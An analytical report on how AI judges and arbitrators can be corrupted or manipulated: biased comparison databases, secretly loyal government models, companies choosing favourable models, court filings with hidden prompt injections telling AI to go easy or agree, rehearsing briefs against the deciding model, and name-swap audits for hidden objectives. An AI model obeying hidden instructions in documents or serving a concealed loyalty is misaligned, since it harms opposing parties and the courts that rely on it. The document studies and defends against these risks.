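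Comparing a ruling with those in similar cases could help catch corruption. A judge who sells a ruling often has to decide the case differently from similar ones, and the comparison makes that harder to hide. But honest judges also depart from earlier cases, for example because the facts are unusual, so a departure doesn't prove corruption.

Suppose, with invented figures, that judges sell 20 of every 1,000 rulings, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the sold rulings and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Supervisors then receive 18 alerts about sold rulings and 49 about honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alerts are false. If alerts harm a judge's career, honest judges will learn to follow the software's recommendations, while corrupt judges will learn to sell only rulings that the software would accept.

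Whoever chooses the comparison cases therefore gains influence over every judge. If an official removed rulings against the police from the database, the next such ruling would look like an outlier, and the judge would have to explain it. The official wouldn't have to contact or threaten her, and she might not know about the change. The corruption in Luzerne County involved two judges and one juvenile court, but the managers of a national comparison system could put pressure on thousands of judges.

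A decentralised court system offers some protection against a corrupt government. Ferrari and colleagues contrast China and Brazil, where strong central direction has helped courts adopt AI widely, with the United States, where fragmented court administration has led to scattered local experiments. They use this contrast mainly to explain uneven adoption, but fragmentation also means that someone who wanted to bias all American courts would have to corrupt many different systems.

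### Who looks for loyalty to the government?

A government that buys a model from a private developer has good reason to check whether someone has deliberately trained it to secretly serve a particular person or organisation (a "secret loyalty"). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that this incentive applies only to some loyalties. An American agency wants to know whether a model favours its developer, and the armed forces want to know whether it favours a foreign state, but neither has the same reason to check whether it favours the president's administration.

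The think tank argues that government offices increasingly rely on a few commercial models to research and draft their work, so even a slight bias in those models could affect many decisions. It adds that the agencies best placed to test the models belong to the executive branch, which also has a great deal of power over the companies that make them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for the chips that developers need, and other parts of the executive bring antitrust cases and approve products for government use.

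A developer could favour the administration without being ordered to, because a company whose income depends on a regulator learns to guess what the regulator wants. Officials can also shape a model in the name of checking it, by testing it, complaining that it is unfair to the government and testing it again. The Foundation calls evaluation "dual-use" for this reason.

The Foundation offers social media as a precedent. During the pandemic, officials in the Biden White House pressed platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation, while publicly discussing legal changes that would hurt the companies. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed them in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case shows that officials pressure technology companies, but not that they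 have asked for a model with a secret loyalty. The Foundation cites no model that has been found to be secretly loyal to an administration.

The executive is also usually less united than the argument assumes. A new president would have strong reason to check whether the model was rigged to favor the previous one, and career officials may object to working with a rigged tool. But a new administration might also find it convenient to keep the model and change whom it favors. By the time an election brings in someone willing to investigate, the model may have influenced several years of decisions.

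The problem is worse in court than in the offices the Foundation describes. In an American federal criminal trial, the prosecutor works for the executive. A judge who relied on the executive's tests of her drafting software might learn that it didn't favour its developer or China without learning whether it favoured the prosecution. The Foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator that doesn't answer to the president, perhaps inside Congress's own audit office. Albania gives some support to the general idea, since a special prosecution office investigated AKSHI's managers there, although it examined their contracts and not their code.

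### Where officials already take bribes

All this compares software with an honest human court, which many people don't have. In a New York Times article by Jakes, republished in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, Rama says that fair dealing is difficult in a small country where everyone is related. Software has no relatives to favor. Jakes also writes that applying for services online has ended an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. If that is right, a simple chatbot and website may have helped ordinary Albanians more than a perfect judge of large tenders would.

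Imperfect software can also leave better evidence than a corrupt official does, because a judge who discriminates or sells a ruling can keep the real reason secret. Brojka describes how public bodies in the Netherlands and elsewhere used AI to decide who qualified for social aid, with discriminatory results. They were able to examine how the system had reached its answers, explain this to the public and withdraw the system.

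Whether software is an improvement depends largely on where the corruption is. Suppose a country's judges sell 200 of every 1,000 ordinary rulings. The country replaces them with software that has a 30 per cent chance of being secretly controlled, and anyone who controls it changes 100 of every 1,000 rulings. The expected number of corrupt rulings per 1,000 falls from 200 to 30. This is a large gain for the café owner, whose case probably interests nobody powerful.

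If a corrupt government runs the software, it almost certainly controls the verdicts, so it can win all ten of ten cases that matter to it, such as charges against opposition politicians. With human judges, it would have to find ten willing ones, any of whom could later testify against it. Automation therefore helps most where clerks and judges take bribes on their own account and the central government is fairly honest. Where the government already controls every judge, its opponents have little to lose from automation, but they also gain nothing if the same government runs the software.

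Some people who distrust human courts may welcome the change. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which Black participants rated courts where judges used AI as more legitimate and fair than White and Hispanic participants did. But the study measured trust, and people could also trust a captured system.

A government could measure how much corruption software like Diella prevents by introducing it first in randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the others. Researchers in other fields measure prevention this way. Jakes writes that nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, because its purpose is to prevent corruption and not to detect it. That is true when a system is introduced everywhere at once.

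Albania's procurement figures would make a poor measure of success. According to Tv Klan, 23.5 per cent of tenders in 2025 went to the only bidder, and officials cancelled 38 per cent of procedures. Rama likes to compare the first figure, which he rounds to 23 per cent, with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. But a rigged tender with two sham bidders looks more competitive in these statistics than an honest one with a single bidder, and prosecutors accuse businessmen in the AKSHI case of taking part in tenders as sham competitors.

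Outside auditors could instead investigate a random sample of decisions in detail. If the software cut the share of rigged tenders from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, they would need to examine roughly 430 tenders run with the software and 430 run without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Albania ran 5,766 procedures in 2025, so it has enough. The auditors would also have to recognise rigged tenders, and might miss those in which a competitor was too frightened to complain.

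For courts, researchers could give the same case files to the software, to local judges and to judges from another country, changing only whether one party has powerful friends. If this changed the local judges' decisions but not the software's, it would support automation. Investigators could also stage cases, as the FBI did in Chicago, and have someone offer the software's technicians a bribe. To test the logs, an outsider with permission could change an instruction or a register entry, then check whether the log shows who did it and whether the agency's managers can delete the record.

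## Can a company win by choosing which model decides?

A company can gain an advantage without tampering with a model if it is allowed to choose which model decides. A company that writes an arbitration clause into its contracts usually has files on its past disputes. It can run them through several models, count how often each rules for the company, and name the most favourable one in its next contract.

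Suppose the café owner's supplier has 1,000 old files about late deliveries. One model accepts a breakdown of the supplier's own lorry as "transport disruption" in 80 per cent of them, and another in 30 per cent. The supplier names the first model, without paying anyone or altering anything. If the café owner's cold-storage unit then arrives late after such a breakdown, she has about a one in five chance of getting her €3,000.

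### The Lemon experiment

Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean tested how much real models differ and described the results in *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). All three have roles at Kleros, a platform that sends online disputes to randomly selected panels of human jurors. Its customers include Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange whose users complain about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges.

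They gave 99 of these complaints to ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the same decision rules the human jurors had received. They then gave the same 99 to Opus 4.8, the next version of Claude.

| Model | Consumer wins | Lemon wins | Lemon's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 | 95% |

Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed in 88 of 99 cases, but in 10 of the 11 cases where they differed, the customer won under Opus 4.7 and lost under Opus 4.8. Only 4 of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 would also have won under Opus 4.8. A high rate of agreement means little when one side nearly always wins, since a program that rejected every claim would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 85 cases.

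A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce such a lopsided split. If the two versions had the same leaning and differed only through randomness, each change would be as likely to help the consumer as to help Lemon. The 11 changes could then fall in 2¹¹, or 2,048, equally likely ways. In one of these all 11 changes favour Lemon, and in 11 of them exactly 10 do, which makes 12. Another 12 are just as lopsided in the consumers' favour. The probability of a split of 10 to 1 or more extreme, in either direction, is therefore 24/2,048, or about 1.2 per cent.

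By the same test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 only 0.1 to 1.3 per cent of the time, depending on how many of the three customers who won when ChatGPT decided also won when Opus 4.7 did.

The test allows for models that answer differently from one run to the next, which matters because Ast, George and Dean don't report running any model twice. But it doesn't correct for selective reporting. Someone who compared five pairs of equally lenient models would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one split this lopsided, and could publish only the most striking result. There is no sign that Ast, George and Dean did this, and they have made their data available for others to check.

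The experiment covers one company and, judging by the example given, some very small sums. Nobody has established how the disputes should have been decided, so we can't say whether 3, 5 or 14 consumer wins is closest to what the customers deserved. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros also uses a testimonial from Lemon in its marketing. Kleros supplies panels of human jurors, so a finding that a single AI model makes an unpredictable judge suits its business.

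### How much models differ in other disputes

Other studies confirm that models disagree about hard cases, but few measure whether the disagreement would help a particular kind of party. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) turned 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented into short questions about who should win. Each of three models answered every question 20 times. Any two of the models agreed on 70 to 79 per cent of answers. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 per cent, even with settings that should minimise randomness.

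Those models are now old. The cases also ranged from criminal law to pensions, so no company could have gained from all the disagreements. To benefit from choosing the model, a company needs one that tends to favor it in the kinds of disputes it has.

The direction in which models lean can change with the type of dispute. *DRAssist* (2025) tested three models on disputes over car insurance and internet domain names. In the domain-name cases, all three leaned towards the complainant, usually a trademark owner, whereas Lemon did well as the defending party. A trademark owner would gain little by choosing among models that all lean its way, but might gain a lot by replacing human panellists with any of them.

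Models also differ in how they read rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models and found that whether a model read a rule broadly or narrowly by default depended on both the model and the rule. The models disagreed less when the researchers told them how to interpret the rule. A company that is allowed to write those instructions has less need to choose a favourable model.

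Some of the disagreement between rulings is noise. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) had models rewrite complaints about American financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, while keeping every fact. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 disagreed in 11 per cent of the Lemon cases. The comparison is rough because the models and complaints were different, but the results differ more in how far the changes favoured one side. No group's writing style changed its rate of winning money by more than half a percentage point, while switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised Lemon's win rate by nine points.

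*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of model matters less than it might seem. Arbel and Hoffman hid a term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Models were right 88 per cent of the time and practising lawyers 59 per cent. Models from different developers kept giving the same answer, while people disagreed much more. If this holds for ordinary contract disputes, a company has more to gain from choosing a friendly human than from choosing a friendly model.

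The models did much worse, at around 60 per cent, when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman also reanalysed a sceptical study by Jonathan Choi, who reworded five contested legal questions 2,000 times each. By their calculation, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on two of the questions in at most 3 per cent of the rewordings, but on two others its verdicts split almost evenly. The choice of model therefore probably matters most in close cases, which may be a small share of a company's disputes but are the ones an honest arbitrator might have decided against it.

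### A strict ruling can be good law

Opus 4.8's rulings for Lemon were not necessarily mistakes. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication records to link the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that customers must prove their case and that a breach at another company could explain the charge.

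Civil courts normally require the claimant to prove her claim, and plenty of human judges would have ruled as Opus 4.8 did. Ast, George and Dean write that Opus 4.8 applied the rule to both sides, so one customer won a case that Opus 4.7 had given to Lemon. But lawmakers can put the burden on the company instead, since it holds the records. American federal law does this when bank customers sue over electronic transfers they say they never authorised.

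Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour. This is harder to defend, because courts in many countries read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found similar strictness in an older model, GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. The human judges were more open to sympathy. Many lawyers would count this in the model's favour, and a company with thorough records and an unsympathetic case would also like such a model.

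Reading the rulings wouldn't reveal whether a company had chosen the model for its own benefit. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of opposite answers the same model had given to the same question. The expert found none of the analysis unsound, because the model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of a model "an exercise of legal judgment". He works for a legal-software company, but the description seems right. A company that writes the clause choosing the model exercises that judgment over its own disputes.

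Choosing the model can be worth a lot of money even when each claim is small. Suppose a company faces 100,000 claims a year of $60 each, and the Lemon results apply to them. The company would win about 9,100 more claims and keep about $545,000 a year by naming Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.7. Every ruling could still be legally defensible. Nobody has sold a ruling, so this is closer to capture than to corruption, at least if the company can keep choosing the model.

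### Choosing a model compared with choosing an arbitrator

The research on American brokerage firms showed that companies already gain from choosing human arbitrators. A model earns no fees from future cases, so it won't adjust its rulings to get chosen again. But the company that runs the arbitration might still offer the models that its largest customers prefer.

A model's leaning is also much easier to measure than a human arbitrator's. Suppose an arbitrator has decided 20 similar disputes, and her long-run rate of ruling for companies is 90 per cent. An estimate from those 20 rulings could easily be off by 13 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a win rate of 86 per cent from one of 95. If the company instead runs a model on 1,000 of its own files, the margin shrinks to about two points. The company can also redraft the clause on transport disruption, testing each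 version on the model, until the model interprets it the way the company wants.

The café owner could run the contract through the same model before signing. But she has no archive of disputes to test the model on, and she probably can't negotiate the clause if she dislikes the answer. Most customers wouldn't check at all. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study of online software shoppers in which only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

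A contract clause that names a model puts the customer at a further disadvantage because it fixes the choice at signing, when only the company is likely to be thinking about disputes. Parties often choose a human arbitrator after a dispute has begun, when each side has a reason to pay attention and can usually object to some names.

Outsiders can measure a model too. A consumer organisation could run a few hundred typical complaints through the model a bank has named and publish the results. Ast, George and Dean expect such groups to push back against choices that favour the company. Nobody could test a human arbitrator's sympathies this way. The company's own tests may also leave documents. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could let each party find out which models the other consulted while drafting a contract and what those models predicted. A spreadsheet ranking models by how often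 customers lose would weaken a company's claim that it chose its model for speed.

### Contracts that name a model

Arbel and Hoffman call a term that names the model a "Choice of Model" clause. Their sample clause refers questions about a missing or ambiguous term first to "Model X, version Y or any successor". They mainly have in mind business contracts in which both sides test the model before signing. They want courts to treat the model's answer as evidence, and they don't recommend letting a model write the decision. They admit that some courts might not enforce such a clause.

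A company could put a similar term in a consumer arbitration agreement and let the model decide the case. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to follow whatever method the contract sets for naming an arbitrator, as Gandall and colleagues note, although a court might doubt that a model counts as an arbitrator. They consider it an open question whether an AI arbitrator would violate the Act's ban on partiality by telling one party in advance how it would rule. A company can get much the same information by testing a publicly available model, without asking an arbitration company for it.

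The words "or any successor" matter because they can change which model decides a claim. Arbel and Hoffman think a clause naming a model without a version should normally cover later versions, as happens when contracts refer to industry standards that change. Opus 4.8 could then decide the claims of customers who signed up when Opus 4.7 was current, although neither they nor the company chose the change.

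A company that can decide when to update the model has a further advantage. Suppose each new version is equally likely to give it a win rate of 86 or 95 per cent. If it has to accept every version, it will win 90.5 per cent of the time on average. If it can choose the best of four versions, there is about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one will give it the higher win rate. Developers retire old models, so the company couldn't keep its preferred version forever.

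Some prediction markets already name the model that will decide the outcome. On Delphi, run by Gensyn, whoever creates a market picks the AI judge, and Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* lists GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 among the options. Traders can see the model, the exact prompt and the data sources before they bet. This is close to the scheme Andrew Hall proposed for a16z crypto, which has backed Gensyn.

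Delphi lets anyone repeat the computation for some models and confirm the model's answer. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* concedes that the AI judge can be wrong, but argues that people can trace a bad result to a specific prompt, model and run. Repeating the run would not reveal that a market's creator had tried several models on a vaguely worded question and picked the one that gave the answer he wanted. Traders can protect themselves by running the published prompt through the named model before they bet.

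Consumer contracts that name a specific model seem to be rare or nonexistent so far. Fortuna Arbitration's standard clause names only the provider, so customers who sign it have no particular model to test. A company that sends Fortuna many disputes could compare its win rate before and after each change of model, and switch providers if the rate fell.

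## Can a litigant manipulate an algorithmic judge?

A litigant can influence an algorithmic judge's ruling by arguing so well that the model gives his case more weight than it deserves, by hiding instructions to the model in his documents, or by tampering with an outside source that the model uses. He usually can't retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

### How easily an argument sways a model

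Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's ruling depends on who argues the case. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A split among senior judges suggests that competent lawyers could decide a case either way.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, under instructions to stay honest and faithful to the facts. The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, with most models used at two levels of reasoning. In each of 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

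The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each should have won half the time if advocacy made no difference. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, the difference between its win rate and 50 per cent.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63 to just over 90 per cent of the time. The table gives results for five of the judges, with advocates who saw only the facts and the legal question. The last column comes from a follow-up test that reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

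| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Rulings that changed when the order was reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the follow-up) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5-nano appears the hardest to sway, but probably only because it couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Its ruling usually changed with the order of the arguments, so it was close to guessing.

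Suttle and Lillis leave open how persuadable a judge should be. A hearing is pointless if the judge never changes her mind, but a judge who always agrees with the better advocate isn't deciding for herself. Suttle and Lillis consider where to draw the line a political question, because it depends on how the justice system should treat people who argue less well.

A new legal point can improve a ruling, whereas smoother wording only helps whoever can pay for it. To separate the two effects, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate model a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and had it argue against the same model without the summary. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins, so legal content plays some part. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked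 it last. The models may be responding to something the graduates didn't value, but this is weak evidence because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

The study did not test human judges on the same cases. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether the models are more persuadable than human judges in similar situations. Rich litigants already hire better lawyers, and software could make that advantage larger or smaller.

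A party who doesn't reply may be at particular risk. In another test, each model decided a case without any arguments, then decided it again after reading an argument for the opposite result. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed their ruling 7 to 19 per cent of the time, while the large DeepSeek and Qwen models did so 74 to 93 per cent of the time. Courts may want models like DeepSeek and Qwen because they can run them on their own computers. If the café owner files a form and never answers the supplier's brief, her result could depend heavily on which group of models the arbitration company chooses from.

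### Hidden instructions

Some litigants have hidden text in their filings to try to make the court's software treat it as instructions. Computer scientists call this prompt injection.

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to AI software in a filing. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, they instructed the software to treat the filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. Galileu, an AI system that Brazil's labour courts use, flagged the passage before the model processed it. The court fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, or about $16,000, and referred them to the bar.

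The opposing side's lawyers normally challenge documents, but the same text might have worked on their software too. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, has warned that opposing lawyers' tools are also exposed, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*.

Other Brazilian cases followed. In Rondônia, the bar suspended a lawyer under investigation over hidden commands in a petition (Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026)). In Bahia, a labour court punished another lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden instruction, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

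In August 2026 Walter Spader, a Connecticut judge, sanctioned a man who was representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical group. The man had hidden text in his filings telling any AI model to agree with him, which he called an audit of the court's systems. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed odd gaps on the page, and that the court doesn't use AI to process filings. Spader punished the attempt anyway and made the man file on paper. Spader found no American ruling on the point and cited the Parauapebas ruling, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*.

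When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against the man. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one informal test, but it suggests that crude attempts to manipulate current models don't always work.

As with bribed judges, the known cases are the ones somebody caught, so they can't tell us how often such attempts succeed.

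### A corrupted source

A model that looks things up can reach a wrong result even if nobody tampers with the case file. The best example comes from bets on the war in Ukraine, though there is no sign that a language model settled them.

Polymarket let people bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. Several of its war contracts name an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, as the main source for the result (CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*). Just before the bet was settled, somebody at the think tank edited the map to show that Russia had taken a key intersection. Polymarket paid out, and by the next morning the map no longer showed the advance. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that people had staked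 $1.3 million and that some stood to profit by 330 times their stake.

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), nobody had approved the edit. The think tank then removed a researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that it had fired him. No one has shown that he placed a bet or took money. The timing is also unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to the morning of 15 November, while the think tank dates the edit to the following night.

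A model applying the same contract would probably have made the same mistake, because the contract required it to rely on the map. Hall, writing for a16z crypto, recommends using several sources. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting each source independently. If the model needs two out of three sources to agree, the chance of a successful attack falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). But news outlets copy one another, so their errors are rarely fully independent.

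A party may also control a source that the model consults. For example, a model might check the supplier's own tracking page to find out why the café owner's delivery was late, and the supplier could falsely write "road closure" there.

### Rehearsing against the judge

When a publicly available model decides a case, a litigant can practise on it beforehand, in private and thousands of times. Lawyers have long practised on colleagues and mock juries, but not on the judge who will decide the case. A litigant couldn't try forty openings on a human judge before the hearing, and if he did, she would remember the earlier ones.

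Suppose the model usually rejects the supplier's reading of "transport disruption" but accepts it in one draft out of 200. If the drafts succeed independently, a supplier who tries 1,000 has a better than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding one that works. At five cents a run, this would cost $50. Some drafts will win by luck, so he would need to rerun the promising ones. He can then reuse the best paragraph. If it raises his win rate by ten percentage points across 1,000 disputes of €3,000 each, it is worth €300,000 to him.

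Suttle and Lillis found preferences in AI judges that a litigant could exploit by rehearsing his case. When one advocate made more separate arguments than the other, Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer about 55 to 57 per cent of the time, while the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. The advocates in the study got no feedback from the judges, so a litigant who tests and revises his brief might gain more than they did. He would still have to guess what his opponent will write, and wording is unlikely to help him much if the delivery note plainly contradicts him.

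The café owner could rehearse too, for far less than a good lawyer charges, so rehearsal might even narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants. But she would have to learn how to do it for a single €3,000 claim, while the supplier can spread the effort over thousands of claims.

### When manipulation is corruption

Wealthier litigants can also hire better advocates before human judges, and hardly anyone calls that corruption. Spader compared the hidden text to secretly contacting a juror, because the other side can't see it or reply. A rehearsed brief is legitimate by that test, since the other side can read and answer it. A Brazilian judicial guidance note, CIJMG (2026), classes hidden instructions as procedural fraud.

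Such fraud falls outside the usual definition of corruption, though the Transparency International essay stretches the idea of corrupt AI to cover people who exploit weaknesses in useful systems. Its example is doctors who alter an image so that software mistakes a harmless mole for cancer and they can sell expensive treatment. But doctors, unlike litigants, hold a position of trust.

Whoever edited the map held one too. If a gambler paid for the edit, it was bribery, even though the editor wasn't deciding a dispute. A technician who sells one party the deciding model's confidential settings is also corrupt, even if the buyer uses them only to write a better brief.

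### Defences and their limits

An operator can try to separate evidence from instructions. One model might copy dates, sums and contract clauses into a fixed form, and a second model might decide the case from the form alone. A hidden command would then be unlikely to reach the second model. But the form would also leave out some of the party's argument, which the adjudicator must consider for the hearing to be fair.

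Operators can also check filings before the model processes them. Thomson Reuters says its legal assistant, CoCounsel, takes in only text visible to the human eye. This is the vendor's own claim, and such a filter wouldn't stop a command that a litigant writes in visible text and presents as argument. According to the Brazilian guidance note, the most effective barrier is a judge's own caution and constant control. Yet AI can enter a judge's work informally. Spader acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare his decision, while checking the work himself, according to the National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can't Secretly Rig It*.

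These measures do nothing about open argument that sways a model too much. An operator could run each case twice, with the parties in opposite order, and send it to a human when the results differ. Judging by the follow-up test, an operator using one of the large OpenAI, Google or Anthropic models would refer 11 to 18 per cent of similarly close cases. Suttle and Lillis also want anyone evaluating a legal decision tool to measure its persuadability and disclose the result, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*.

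### Secrecy against transparency

Keeping the deciding model and its instructions secret would make rehearsal harder, because litigants would have to practise on a substitute. It would also prevent the café owner from checking whether the instructions favour suppliers, and protect a technician who had taken money to change them. Hall proposes publishing the exact model and prompt, which lets traders inspect them but also lets anyone rehearse against them.

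Some litigants could also identify a secret model more easily than others. A supplier with 2,000 past rulings could compare them with the output of public models and perhaps identify the one that wrote them, but the café owner has no past rulings to compare. Secrecy may not prevent much rehearsal anyway, because different models judge advocacy similarly in some respects. GPT-4o was the least persuasive advocate whichever model judged, so a brief polished on one model would probably do fairly well before another.

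An operator could instead publish five approved models with their instructions and draw one at random after both sides have filed. Anyone could test all five for bias, but a trick that worked on only one of them would have a one in five chance of success.

Another option is to publish a digital fingerprint of the settings in advance and reveal the settings themselves after the ruling. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the settings, so the parties could confirm that nobody had altered them during the case. But the café owner would have to sign the contract without seeing the settings, and the supplier could use them to rehearse for its next case unless the operator changed them each time.

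For small claims, it may be fairer to allow rehearsal and give both parties the same number of free trial runs on the deciding model. The supplier would still have more practice, but the café owner could find out how the model interprets "transport disruption" before she pays to file her claim.

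## Can an audit find a hidden objective?

An auditor can give a model the same case twice with the parties' names exchanged, which nobody can do with a human judge. Suppose the supplier's side wins the café dispute but loses when the names are exchanged. Only the names changed, so they may have decided the case. A test like this can reveal a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. It works well if the auditor knows which party to suspect, but much less well otherwise.

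### Exchanging the parties' names

To test whether a model favours one supplier, an auditor could collect old disputes between suppliers and customers and toss a coin for each to decide which side gets that supplier's name. The other side gets an invented name. The supplier's name is then equally likely to go to the stronger or the weaker side, so an impartial model should give it about half the wins, whatever the merits of the cases.

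If the model really gives the name a win rate of *p*, the number of files she needs is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real lean at 80 per cent. To detect a win rate of 55 per cent, the auditor needs about 780 files. An impartial model would give the name about 390 wins, and the auditor would raise the alarm at more than 417 or fewer than 363.

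| Win rate of the supplier's name | Files needed | Cost at five cents a run | Extra wins in 100,000 disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 190 | $10 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 780 | $39 | 5,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $245 | 2,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $980 | 1,000 |

Testing for even a very small bias takes little computing. Suitable case files are harder to get, since few arbitration companies have 19,600 similar disputes. A model could write more, but invented disputes may lack whatever feature of real ones triggers the bias.

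The auditor needs fewer files if she runs each one twice, with the names exchanged the second time. If the model always gave the same answer to the same file, a win rate of 55 per cent would mean that the side with the supplier's name won both runs in one file out of ten and never lost both. About 80 files would then be enough. But models also change their rulings for no good reason. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers, and a strong one, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the answers appeared in the opposite order. If 15 per cent of rulings changed by chance, half of them in each direction, the auditor would need about 190 files. She should keep the order of the briefs fixed when she exchanges the names, or she will measure both effects at once.

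The auditor should also use disputes that could reasonably go either way. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found that models strongly preferred familiar brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that the preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. If judging works the same way, a model that favours the supplier in close cases would still pass a test on one-sided disputes.

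Averages can hide effects on individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined software that summarises and scores job applications. Changing only the applicant's name changed some scores a lot, although the differences between groups vanished on average. An auditor should therefore look at the individual files where the ruling changed as well as the total. She should also submit each version of a file separately so that the model can't compare them, as *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did when it altered one fact at a time in real judicial documents.

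### What tests of this kind have found

The obvious first test is whether a model favours its own developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined whether models play down their makers' controversies, and used other models to grade the answers. It also checked whether those graders favoured their own makers, and found no statistically significant favouritism among models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring about graders, but grading an answer differs from ruling on a claim for money.

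*Value Leakage* (2026) attached the names of AI companies to otherwise identical posts and asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Each model gave 3,000 answers with its own maker's name, 15,000 with other companies' names and 3,000 with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 per cent lower when the name was Google's. An auditor who looked only for favouritism towards the developer would have missed this bias in the opposite direction.

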